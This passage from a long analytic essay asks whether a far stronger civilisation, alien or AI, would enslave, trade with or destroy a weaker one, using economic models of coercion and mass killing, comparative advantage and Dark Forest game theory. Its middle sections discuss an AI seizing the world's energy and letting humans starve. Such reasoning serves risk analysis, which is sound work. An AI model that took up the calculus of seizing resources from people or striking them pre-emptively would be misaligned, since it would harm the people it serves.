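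This research offers two reasons to doubt that a far more powerful civilisation would enslave a weaker one. First, a civilisation able to build self-copying machines would have no shortage of workers, which is Domar's motive for slavery. Second, Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coercion to work badly where workers have to invest in the relationship with their employer, for example by learning skills useful only to that employer. Force works better for making people dig than for getting the inventions and ideas that Lane thinks an advanced civilisation would want.

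### When people are in the way

Conquerors may leave alone a people whose labour they don't need, but they may also see it as an obstacle if they want its land. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that the treatment of a conquered people depends largely on whether the conquerors want its land or its labour. Rulers who live off native labour need the natives to survive, but settlers come to stay and mainly want land, which the natives already occupy.

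Wolfe's clearest comparison is between enslaved Africans and Native Americans in the United States. A slave's children added to the owner's wealth, and American law and custom came to count anyone with an African ancestor as black. More Native Americans meant more people with a claim to land, and the rules for them tended to work the other way, so people with mixed ancestry could lose their status as Indians. Wolfe also counts expulsion, taking children from their families and forced assimilation as "elimination".

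Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests one way to reconcile Wolfe with Domar, who expects plentiful land to make people worth enslaving. People living in their own country know the land and have relatives nearby, so they can escape more easily than captives shipped across an ocean. Settlers short of workers might therefore expel the local people and import forced labourers. But conquerors often want both land and labour, Wolfe's two motives, and their priority may shift from labour to land within a decade or so.

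There have been roughly fifty large-scale killings and expulsions of civilians since the Second World War. The perpetrators planned most of them carefully and carried them out for reasons other than military need. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) formally models when the winner of a conflict will massacre the losers. In the model, the winner weighs the value of the losers' labour against their claim on income from natural resources such as oil.

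A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose a country's resources bring in R a year, which its people must share equally. There are W winners and N losers, and each loser's work is worth *s* a year to the winners. If the losers live, the winners receive

R × W ÷ (W + N) + s × N

If the winners kill them all, they receive R. Ignoring any other costs, killing pays when

s < R ÷ (W + N)

Winners gain by killing a loser when his work is worth less than one person's share of the resources. With 60 winners, 40 losers and an income of 100 from the resources, that share is 1. A loser whose work is worth 2 is worth keeping alive, but if a new oil field raises the income to 300, the share rises to 3 and the winners gain by killing him. Killing only some of the losers is never the best choice in this version, because each death raises the gain from the next.

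The sharing rule perversely gives the winners a reason to kill, because every survivor is guaranteed a share of the oil and so leaves less for the rest. If the winners could keep all the oil, they would gain nothing by killing people who also do useful work. Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killings are most likely where resource income is large, labour is unproductive, society is polarised, and institutions limit how unequally the winners can divide the income. They tested the model on data about countries and individual ethnic groups, and the results supported the predicted role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors. Such data cannot show what the killers were thinking, but they fit the model better than they fit the idea that massacres are mere outbursts of hatred.

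A working-paper version of *Strategic Mass Killings* adds that massacres are more likely in civil wars than in wars between states. A victorious state can take a neighbour's oil without giving the neighbour's citizens a share, so it gains less by reducing their number. Contact between two civilisations is more like a war between states, which should weaken the motive for killing. However, everyone alive takes up space and uses food and energy. If the stronger side wants all of the land or energy, each survivor leaves it with less, even if he has no legal claim to anything.

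The working paper also found that groups fight harder when they expect a massacre if they lose. That increases an attacker's losses and gives it a reason to offer terms, as Athens did at Melos. This reason weakens as the gap in power widens, because the attacker has less to fear from even desperate resistance.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual argument for optimism about trade is that a weaker people will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a good it can produce by giving up less of other goods than the stronger side would. If the stronger side is a hundred times better at making tools but only ten times better at growing food, the weaker side has a comparative advantage in food.

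| | Tools made in an hour | Baskets of food grown in an hour | Tools given up for each basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Weak side | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the two sides trade one tool for one basket of food, a weak worker can grow 5 baskets in an hour and trade them for 5 tools, but could make only 1 tool in that time. The strong side can make 5 tools in 3 minutes, but would need 6 minutes to grow 5 baskets. Both sides gain from the trade, as they would at any rate between 0.2 and 2 tools per basket.

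The principle of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, so it doesn't show that trade is more profitable than theft. If the weak side works 1,000 hours a day growing food for sale, the strong side gains the equivalent of 5,000 tools a day. If the strong side could gain 8,000 a day by driving the weak side off its land, after subtracting the resources used in the attack, seizure would be more profitable, and the principle would still be correct.

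The principle also does not guarantee that the weak can earn a living. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work using 1 kilowatt-hour, and the employer is short of energy. The employer will give a worker at most 1 kilowatt-hour for that day's work, less than half of what his body needs, so he starves. He can survive if he owns land or a power source, but only as long as he keeps it, and the strong may want it.

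### Ants and horses

Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for us, contrary to people who dismiss trade between very unequal parties by saying that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops, look for smoke inside walls or carry glue into cracks. We couldn't get most of this by force, since at best we could kill them and take their dirt. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so we might hire it for around $5 of sugar a day. For that, it could probably sweep up the crumbs in a small cafeteria, while light cleaning can cost about $35 an hour.

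These are rough guesses, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. We don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. If we could, even a colony that was otherwise useless to us could offer to leave the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, which would save us the trouble of killing it. Grace points out that humans and AI systems can already communicate, so this obstacle would not apply to them. It also wouldn't apply to an alien civilisation that had learned to exchange messages with us.

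But she accepts that in one respect we may be worse placed than the ants, because ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything humans do. The offer to move out of the way is also worth something only while there is somewhere to go, and a power that wants the whole planet would leave us nowhere. If we could bargain with ants before building a road through their nest, we might use a little less poison, but the ants would still have to leave.

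Horses are a harder case for optimists, because humans did find a way to direct their work. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the steam engine was introduced, but fewer than two million by 1924. The internal combustion engine had taken over hauling, ploughing and transport. Horses could still pull things, and all of them could have stayed in work at a low enough price, but that price would not have covered their feed.

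The example of horses does not refute comparative advantage, because horses never traded. They owned nothing, could not learn a new occupation and had no say in how many foals their owners bred. Humans facing a stronger power might have land, savings and the ability to move into whatever work remained, and those with enough property might live well without working. The example therefore applies best to a people that has already lost its property and lives at the discretion of others. Such a people is safe only while its work is worth more than it costs to support them, or while its masters like having them around.

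### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case that a much stronger party would rather trade. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a contract couldn't prevent an all-out attack, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But they hope many small, enforceable deals would make peace more profitable than war.

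In their model, each side chooses between attacking and trading. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000, the other gets nothing, and the game ends. If both trade, each gets 3 and they can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking alone. Even then, mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

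The numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on the stronger power being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones, and write that including it would generally require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 3 but counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only about 300. For trade to beat the 5,000 gained by attacking, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent a trade. With one trade a day, even a fairly impatient power, which discounts the future by nearly a fifth a year, would still prefer to trade. With one trade a year, almost any impatience would make it attack. The same limit applies to a patient power that could invest what it seized, because at any return above 0.06 per cent a round, 5,000 would earn more than the 3 it gets from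 trading.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace parties. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In most of these cases, though, each side could do the other serious harm, so we can learn little from these findings about the effect of trade when only one side can.

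They argue that the gains from trade can last as AI becomes far more capable, and may even grow. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. The better it gets at this, the more primes it gives up when it uses computing power to repair its own servers, and the more it would pay a human to do the repairs. But this is true only if the AI improves faster at finding primes than at repairs. If the strong side in the table above became a thousand times better at producing both tools and food, it would still gain 5 tools from each hour of the weak side's work, but it could make those 5 tools itself in less than a fifth of a second.

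A reader's comment on *AI alignment through comparative advantage* objects that an AI might use its resources to make more copies of itself instead of hiring humans. A person gains by leaving some tasks to others because their working hours are fixed, but an AI can add copies to do more work. Salib and Goldstein reply, in effect, that copies need chips and power, so the AI will still run short of something. Whether it gains more from trade or from seizure then depends on whether humans need the same thing. An AI short of chips could give humans energy in exchange for work and save its chips for more valuable tasks. An AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and, as they put it, let humans "starve in the dark".

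They suggest that a powerful AI might escape this conflict by inventing fusion power, which would make chips the scarce resource again. That could work for a while, but an agent with unbounded aims would use the new energy to make and run more chips until energy ran short again. On a planet, it would also eventually reach the limit on how much waste heat the planet can shed. How long trade protects the weaker side then depends on how quickly the stronger side grows and whether it ever has enough resources to satisfy its aims.

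## Would the strong strike because the weak might catch up?

A power may attack a weaker people that it fears could become a threat, even if it earns more by trading with them than by seizing their land. Trade can add to this fear by making the weaker partner richer. The simplest way to test this reasoning is to consider only two players, one strong and one growing.

### A promise that binds nobody

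Two sides can usually both gain by settling and sharing what a war would destroy, as in Salib and Goldstein's example. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell asks why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose everything at stake is worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and the strong side has a 90% chance of winning. By fighting, the strong side expects 72 and the weak side 8. The 20 that war would destroy is the bargaining surplus. Powell shows that if these numbers are fixed and both sides know them, the side facing a demand always does better to give in than to fight, however large the demand.

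Now suppose the weak side is growing and will soon have an even chance of winning. It would then expect 40 from a war and accept no less in peace, leaving the strong side at most 60. The strong side expects 72 from attacking now. The weak side would willingly promise to settle for 20, which is more than twice what it expects from a war today. The commitment problem is that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, and both sides know this.

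The strong side attacks when

its gain from war now + the weak side's gain from war later > everything at stake

Under an equivalent condition, which Dam attributes to Powell and to Colin Krainin (2017), a declining state fights a rising one when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus. In the example, the weak side's prospects in a war rise by 32, from 8 to 40, which exceeds the surplus of 20. If the weak side's chance of winning rose to only 30 per cent, the shift would be 16 and the two sides could reach a deal.

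Slow growth is less dangerous, but how much less depends on the strong side's patience. Suppose the weak side needs 50 years to reach even odds and lets the strong side take everything until then. If the strong side discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, the 40 it will eventually lose is worth about 15 today. Peace is worth about 85 to it, so it has no reason to attack. If it discounts the future by only 0.1 per cent a year, the loss is worth about 38 today and peace about 62, so it attacks. Patience therefore makes the strong side more willing to start a war, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's model it made a strong power more willing to trade.

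A wide gap in power also makes preventive war more likely, because war would destroy less. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, the weak side's chance of winning has to rise by 25 percentage points before the strong side prefers to attack. If war would destroy only 1 per cent, a rise from 1 per cent to just over 2 per cent is enough. A far more powerful civilisation might therefore attack over a change that two equal states would ignore.

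This motive for striking requires a rise in the weak side's chance of winning, not merely in its wealth. If the strong side grows just as fast, that chance may never change. The two sides might also strike a bargain in which the weaker one accepts inspectors or a ban on certain weapons, stopping the shift that frightens the stronger one. That would be a form of subjugation, and the strong side would have to enforce it, which is much easier across a border than across 50 light years.

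### Why knowing each other is not enough

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) separates this problem from the more familiar one of mistrust. In its account of commitment problems, two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. They still fight, because each knows that the other would use an advantage if it had one. So the weaker people's inability to commit itself (the second half of T3) can cause a war even when the power can learn its intentions (contrary to the first half). Better information would prevent the war only if it showed that the weaker people would not use its new strength.

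Fearon illustrates pre-emptive attack with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of many future meetings does not help, because a dead man cannot punish his killer.

The gunslingers' problem depends on how much it helps to shoot first. If A wins with probability *p*₁ when it attacks and *p*₂ when it waits for B to attack, no peaceful deal can satisfy both sides when

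p₁ − p₂ > A's cost of war + B's cost of war

with each cost measured as a share of what is at stake. A power that would win 99 per cent of the time by striking first and 98 per cent by waiting gains only one percentage point from surprise. This is why pre-emption matters less when the gap is wide. If the weaker side has a weapon that could cut the second figure to 40 per cent, surprise is worth 59 points and the power has a strong reason to shoot first.

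Powell describes another reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state that relies on deterrence must keep paying for forces indefinitely, and it may find it cheaper to remove the threat. Suppose watching and containing a weaker neighbour costs 2 a year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, that permanent expense is equivalent to paying about 50 today, so a war with an expected cost of 30 would save money. A very advanced civilisation might be able to keep watch at almost no cost, which would largely remove this motive.

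### What Liu's axioms leave out

Liu's argument is about civilisations that know almost nothing of each other and may not want to bargain over anything. His axioms say only that survival comes first and that civilisations grow while matter stays limited. changkun shows that these axioms do not imply attack by describing four situations in which both hold and peace can last:

- Each civilisation can verify that the other is peaceful.
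- Some outside power punishes attackers.
- Defence is so much easier than attack that first strikes almost never succeed.
- The two sides deal with each other so often that neither wants to lose the benefits of future cooperation.

The last of these depends on distance and patience. Suppose one round of dealings takes a century. Mutual restraint gives each side 2 points a round, attacking a peaceful neighbour gives the attacker 3, and mutual attack gives both sides nothing. If an attack ends all future cooperation, restraint is worthwhile only for a side that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. A civilisation that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values the next round at about 37 per cent of the present one, which is just enough for restraint. At 2 per cent a year the figure is about 14 per cent, so it attacks. This kind of cooperation also works only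 if the victim survives to retaliate, as Fearon's gunslingers show.

To derive the Dark Forest from the axioms, changkun adds five conditions: no authority can enforce agreements, no message can prove peaceful intentions, nothing travels faster than light, technology can advance suddenly, and a first strike can improve the attacker's chance of survival. The formal model does not use the limited supply of matter. Competition for resources might make more civilisations hostile, but the derivation depends on fear.

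### When striking beats waiting

In changkun's model, two civilisations have found each other, and each can strike or wait. An attacker loses K by striking and destroys its target with probability *q*. A civilisation that goes extinct loses M, which is far larger than any other loss. If a strike fails, the target learns who attacked it and strikes back with the same chance of success.

Let *r* be the probability that the other side strikes. A civilisation that waits expects to lose r × q × M. A civilisation that strikes pays K and dies only if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, so it expects to lose (1 − q) × q × M + K. Dividing both by qM shows that striking is better when

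r > 1 − q + K ÷ (qM)

Suppose launching a strike is 1 per cent as bad for a civilisation as extinction. If strikes succeed nine times in ten, the civilisation should strike when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 11 per cent. If they succeed half the time, that chance has to be above 52 per cent. If they succeed only one time in ten, striking is never the better choice.

In this model, even a civilisation that puts survival above everything else would not attack on the slightest suspicion, because a failed attack can also lead to extinction. Raising M makes the cost of the strike less important, but the threshold for attacking never falls below 1 − q.

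The next step is to estimate *r*. Some civilisations will strike whatever anyone else does, and changkun writes π for the chance of meeting one. π counts both civilisations that are hostile now and those that may become a lethal threat before anyone can check. If 5 per cent are hostile and 20 per cent of the rest could become a threat in that time, π is 24 per cent. This treats every civilisation that becomes able to destroy others as willing to do so, an assumption that changkun acknowledges does not follow from sudden progress. If few of them would want to, π stays close to 5 per cent.

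Peaceful civilisations strike only if they think they are likely enough to be attacked. Suppose a strike succeeds 70 per cent of the time and has almost no drawback apart from the risk of failure. Striking is then the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 30 per cent. Suppose also that π, the chance of being attacked even if peaceful civilisations wait, is 10 per cent. If peaceful civilisations expect each other to wait, that chance is below the threshold and waiting is best. If they expect each other to strike, an attack is certain and striking is best. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so restraint and mutual attack are both stable. If π rises above 30 per cent, only mutual attack is stable.

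### Where the chain of suspicion stops

In Liu's chain of suspicion, even a small fear is supposed to grow until it leads to attack, because each civilisation's fear gives others more to fear. In an earlier version of the article, changkun accepted this and calculated that the chance of attack always rises to certainty. A 10 per cent chance would rise to 19 per cent, then 27, then 34, and keep rising.

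The revised article, whose formal claims changkun checked with the proof-checking program Lean, shows that this calculation tacitly assumes the share of peaceful civilisations willing to strike equals the perceived chance of attack, so a perceived chance of 10 per cent makes a tenth of them strike. This requires some to strike when they see almost no chance of attack. If they would all strike only at a perceived chance of 30 per cent or more, none strike at 10 per cent, and the chain goes no further.

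This escalation can also stop partway. Suppose a fifth of peaceful civilisations are nervous and would strike at a 5 per cent chance of attack, while the rest would strike only at 50 per cent. If π starts at 10 per cent, the nervous ones raise the chance of attack to 28 per cent, and it stays there because that is too low for the rest to strike. If the rest had a threshold of 25 per cent, they would strike too. Whether the escalation stops therefore depends on more than each side being able to wonder what the other is thinking.

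The model still partly supports Liu's pessimism. Restraint is better for both sides, but attacking can be the safer choice. If π is 10 per cent and a civilisation thinks a peaceful stranger is equally likely to strike or wait, it puts the total chance of attack at 55 per cent. That is well above the 30 per cent threshold, so attack is risk-dominant. If each side's estimate of *q* is only slightly inaccurate, changkun proves that both will strike whenever their estimate is clearly above (1 − π) ÷ 2, which is 45 per cent here.

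That result fits the warning by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, that first contact could end in mutual destruction. They argue that we learn what foreign words mean by seeing how people use them, and that two civilisations exchanging signals across space share no setting in which to do this. The two sides therefore cannot reassure each other, and fear may push both to strike first. In changkun's model, the same thing can happen even with a perfect translation, because words alone prove nothing, but only if strikes succeed often enough.

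According to Dam, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis themselves thought it "might be premature" to conclude that humans ought to strike first. Their scenario of mutual destruction also fits civilisations of nearly equal power better than a strong one and a weak one. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) later questioned whether such an encounter would involve only two players.

A message can prove peaceful intent if sending it requires a sacrifice that a hostile sender would not make. In a simple version with two types of civilisation, changkun finds that a signal separates them when a peaceful sender gives up no more than being trusted is worth, and a hostile sender gives up at least that much. Destroying one's own long-range weapons might work, since a civilisation that never meant to use them gives up less. However, this would prove only what that civilisation wants now. Its descendants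 could rebuild the weapons, so the commitment problem would remain.

### When only one side can do much harm

In changkun's theorem both sides have the same chance of a successful strike, which is not the situation of a far more powerful civilisation facing a weak one. The following extension to unequal sides is not changkun's, but it needs only one change. Let *q*ₛ be the chance that the strong side's strike destroys the weak side, and *q*𝓌 the chance that the weak side's strike destroys the strong side. If the strong side waits, it expects to lose r × q𝓌 × M. If it strikes, it expects to lose (1 − qₛ) × q𝓌 × M + K. It does better to strike when

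r > 1 − qₛ + K ÷ (q𝓌M)

The table applies this to three cases in which a strike costs a thousandth as much as extinction.

| The other side | Chance that the strong side's strike succeeds | Chance that the other side's strike succeeds | The strong side strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 0.05% | never |
| Weak but growing | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| An equal | 50% | 50% | about 50% |

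In the first case the formula gives a threshold of 201 per cent, so even a certain attack would not justify a strike. The attack would almost certainly fail, and preventing it would leave the stronger side worse off than enduring it. A power that wants resources may still take the weaker people's land, but it would have no reason to attack them out of fear.

As a weak civilisation grows stronger, the risk that it will be attacked first rises and then falls. The risk is highest when it can do enough harm to be worth attacking but not enough to make an attack dangerous. As it approaches equality, an attack becomes less likely to succeed and its retaliation would do more damage, so the stronger civilisation needs a much stronger reason to strike.

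The same formula covers the two-player model that Kwan Hong Tan published in September 2026. Dam reports that in this model a civilisation that has received a signal attacks if and only if μ ≥ C ÷ D. Presumably, μ is the chance that the sender is hostile, C is what the attacker would lose by attacking, and D is the damage that an attack would prevent. If the strong side's strike is certain to succeed, the threshold above becomes K ÷ (q𝓌M), which has the same form. Tan deliberately leaves out third parties, which could increase C.

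Much then depends on how strictly a power follows T1 and puts survival first. If it does so without exception, K is negligible beside M, and even a tiny chance that the weaker side could destroy it is a motive to strike. Such a power, with a strike that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, attacks once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1 per cent. If the power will accept a little risk to avoid the expense of a war or the guilt of killing a people, K matters and a nearly harmless neighbour is safe.

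A power that could watch a harmless people closely and strike at once would lose nothing by waiting, because it could act when a danger appeared. From 50 light years away, it would see them as they were 50 years ago, and its strike would take at least another 50 years to arrive. It would therefore have to guess how much they would grow over at least a century.

Suppose the weaker people has a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerous during that century, a 10 per cent chance of attacking if it does, and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if it attacks. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 per cent of M. A strike would be worthwhile if it meant losing 0.1 per cent of M, but not if it meant losing 1 per cent. The delay caused by distance gives a power a reason to act early, but it also makes a strike less reliable, because the target may grow or spread before the strike arrives.

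### What changkun's simulated civilisations did

The formulas assume that each side knows the other has found it. To see what happens without that assumption, changkun ran two simulations that include the delay imposed by the speed of light. Each setting ran twelve times, for 3,000 steps each time.

The first simulation works by natural selection. It has 100 civilisations at random positions, and each inherits a tendency to strike whatever it finds. A civilisation that survives a strike hits back, and any strike may reveal the attacker to others. The offspring of survivors replace civilisations that die, and survivors with more peaceful contacts have more offspring. In the standard setting, 10 per cent of civilisations are always hostile and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. Among the others, the tendency to strike fell to 2 per cent or less in every run.

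The two-player theory suggested the opposite, since at these values attack is risk-dominant. The simulation differed because most civilisations in it had not yet noticed the neighbour that found them, so striking them removed few real threats and often put the attacker in danger. Striking persisted only when changkun made 30 per cent of civilisations hostile, let strikes succeed 95 per cent of the time and hid the strikes from everyone else. Even then, it was the majority behaviour in only four of the twelve runs.

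The second simulation is closer to the case of a strong power and a weak one. Civilisations appear at different times, start small and grow on resources they share with their neighbours. Occasionally one becomes five times more capable in a single step. The more capable an attacker is compared with its target, the more likely its strike is to succeed. Each civilisation uses the strikes it has seen to estimate the danger, and decides by a version of changkun's formulas adjusted for unequal sides and for cases where only one side has discovered the other.

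The civilisations that were not hostile still attacked many of those they found:

| Size of the civilisation found | Share that non-hostile civilisations struck |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | none |

The median across all sizes was 36 per cent, and it was 37 per cent when changkun removed the hostile civilisations, so the attacks did not depend on anyone wanting to do harm. Without the sudden jumps in ability the figure fell to 18 per cent, which supports Liu's claim that the technological explosion makes the universe more dangerous. About 20 civilisations were alive at a time, and a median of 13 per cent of newcomers lived for 100 steps. When changkun held every civilisation's ability equal and fixed, nobody struck first and about 160 were alive.

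These results depend heavily on how much a civilisation loses by attacking. In the main setting, a strike set the attacker back one two-thousandth as much as extinction would. When changkun raised this to a twentieth, attacks almost stopped, with a median of 1 per cent. But a twentieth is an enormous loss for a civilisation that values survival above all else. Weapons and fuel alone would hardly add up to that much, though the danger of being seen or a strong moral objection to killing might.

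The simulation shows that the theory favours attacks on the weak much more than attacks on equals, and that a civilisation too small to harm anyone today can still attract a strike because of what it may become. It can't show that real civilisations would behave this way, because changkun chose the settings and programmed the civilisations to follow the theory.

### What a conscience changes

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) presents a different model, in which attacking can carry a moral cost. Two civilisations develop technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The more advanced a civilisation is, the farther it can see and attack. On its turn it can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds, while an attack on a stronger one has no effect.

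A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A selfish civilisation loses no points for attacking, and a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1. Kuusela and Roy also varied how deeply the civilisations reason about each other. At the first level, a civilisation assumes the other acts at random. At the second, it assumes the other is a rational planner that reasons at the first level.

In long runs, attacks made up about half of all actions when attacking carried a reward and became rare once it carried a penalty. Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilisations always produce a warlike universe. Fear explains only some of the attacks. When attacking carried neither a reward nor a penalty, the stronger side attacked on roughly half its turns, but by then its rival was so weak that the stronger side could foresee no benefit from a preventive attack. It had nothing to gain or lose by attacking,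 so it could choose at random.

In their next experiments, Kuusela and Roy tested the effect of fear more directly by giving the stronger civilisation some reason to believe that the weaker one would overtake it. They then calculated the stronger civilisation's best first move.

| The stronger civilisation | What it assumes about the weaker one | How often it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A rational planner, also selfish | Always |
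| Weakly universalist | Acts at random | More often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| Weakly universalist | A rational planner, also weakly universalist | Never |
| Weakly universalist | A rational planner, with a 50% chance of being selfish | Up to about 23% of the time |

In the second row, the stronger side fears that its neighbour might attack for no reason. In the third, it works out that a neighbour with some conscience would gain nothing by attacking after overtaking it, so it can safely wait. Considering the neighbour's reasoning therefore stopped the attacks, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The attacks returned only when the stronger side both doubted its neighbour's morals and thought the neighbour was likely to overtake it.

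The figure of 23 per cent has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points either way. The overall pattern is better supported. Attacks occurred in all eight settings where the stronger side thought it would probably be overtaken, at rates from 3 to 23 per cent, and in none of the eight where it thought this less likely.

These civilisations also care more about others than the label "weakly universalist" suggests. The value of 0.1 means that they consider destroying another civilisation a tenth as bad as being destroyed themselves. Leaving aside discounting, such a civilisation would accept almost a one in ten chance of being destroyed before it would destroy a neighbour. Few governments have shown that much restraint towards a foreign people. A civilisation that cared less about others would be closer to the selfish case, in which the stronger side always attacked.

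Several of the model's assumptions make striking first more attractive than it might really be. In the model, each civilisation knows where the other is, attacks arrive instantly, and an attack on a weaker civilisation leaves no survivors able to retaliate. The two cannot talk, although Kuusela and Roy think a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might be possible. The model also has no third civilisation that could see the attack.

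## Can an attacker count on going unpunished?

A real attacker could not be sure of leaving no survivors or witnesses, as attackers in Kuusela and Roy's model can. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) doubts both that attacking would leave the more powerful civilisation safer than waiting (T4) and that no witness would punish it severely (T5). MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Korhonen concludes that a civilisation with reason to fear another also has reason to fear retaliation if it strikes first.

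### What the attacker cannot find out

Any plan of attack would rely on old information. If the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. With only 100,000 civilisations, it would be nearly 900 years old. An attacker that wants to be rid of a future rival must destroy every settlement from which the rival could recover, including those founded after the weapons left. Old information hardly matters to victims who want revenge, because they only need to do a lot of damage.

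The attacker also can't be sure how advanced its target is. Two civilisations that arose at different times are unlikely to be evenly matched, but a signal may not show which is ahead, because people keep using old technology for pleasure long after something better has replaced it. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century invader who sees sails off a modern seaside resort and decides that his war galleon is safe. Experience would make such mistakes rarer, but a civilisation could gain that experience only by fighting several others and surviving.

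An advanced civilisation could exploit this uncertainty by setting up a decoy that looks like a weak civilisation, or by secretly watching over a real one, and destroying whoever attacks. Korhonen calls this "bear-baiting". Nobody knows whether anyone does it, but even a slight suspicion could deter an attacker. In the earlier example of a weak people that might become dangerous within a century, the expected loss from waiting was 0.5 per cent of the loss from extinction. If more than one in 200 such targets is bait, and attacking bait leads to extinction, attacking is riskier than waiting.

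A very old power might escape most of these difficulties. It could have placed automated sentinels in most star systems long ago, close enough to report on a young civilisation and attack it without centuries of delay. Korhonen replies that a hostile power with sentinels would have been foolish to wait until its victims had developed technology. This is a reason to doubt that such a power is watching Earth, but it doesn't show that delay would restrain a power that had sentinels.

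### Survivors

Any survivors of an attack learn that somebody is able and willing to attack them from another star. Korhonen argues that the two sides could hardly monitor a truce, so the attacker can be sure of its safety only if it kills everyone. Killing everyone becomes much harder once the victims live in more than one place. He thinks humanity will probably have its first permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years.

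He adds that 5,000 survivors, growing by 1 per cent a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, and 700 would require growth of 2 per cent. The correction makes little difference to his argument, because a power that exterminates a people to secure its long-term future gains little from a delay of 700 or 1,400 years.

Survivors would not need to match the attacker's forces to retaliate, because any fast starship is also a weapon. One tonne travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. At three quarters of the speed of light, it carries more energy than the world's nuclear stockpile. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble could detect an incoming probe like Daedalus, a 1970s starship design, only 12 to 24 hours before it hit Earth.

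A large technological lead might not remove this vulnerability. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider a civilisation living on ships so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. With about the energy output of one star, it could spread across the galaxy, and its members could cross the galaxy within a human lifetime. But 5,000 years of history elsewhere would pass in six months on board, so a dangerous rival could appear suddenly. The ships would also be easy to destroy, since anything in their path would hit them at nearly the speed of light. Reiss and Feng think this gives such a civilisation a strong motive for Dark Forest behaviour, so vulnerability may lead a strong power to strike early instead of holding back.

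### Multiplying the risks

Korhonen lists four things that must all go right for an attacker to escape punishment:

- It correctly identifies everything it needs to destroy.
- It hits those targets with enough force.
- The attack permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate.
- No other civilisation is able and willing to attack it in response.

He multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the product from 1:

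P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no avenger)

An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each has an 18.5 per cent chance of being punished. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent. To lower the chance to 1 per cent, it would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each.

Korhonen uses studies of nuclear strategy to estimate how much risk would deter an attacker. One study treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities held about 8 per cent of the country's people, so he suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything the attacker has would be enough. An 18.5 per cent chance of total destruction is an expected loss of 18.5 per cent, well above that range.

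Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the factors are independent, or if each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The factors probably aren't independent, because good intelligence would help with finding the targets, hitting them and making sure nothing survived. The table shows how much this could change the result.

| Confidence in each factor | Chance of punishment if the factors are independent | If all four fail together or not at all | If no two ever fail together |
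|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 10% | 40% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

Korhonen's figures are therefore close to the highest possible for a given level of confidence, and the true risk could be much lower. But the attacker may be overconfident. Its first three estimates all depend on the same set of old observations, so if it has misjudged how fast the target is growing, all three are probably too high.

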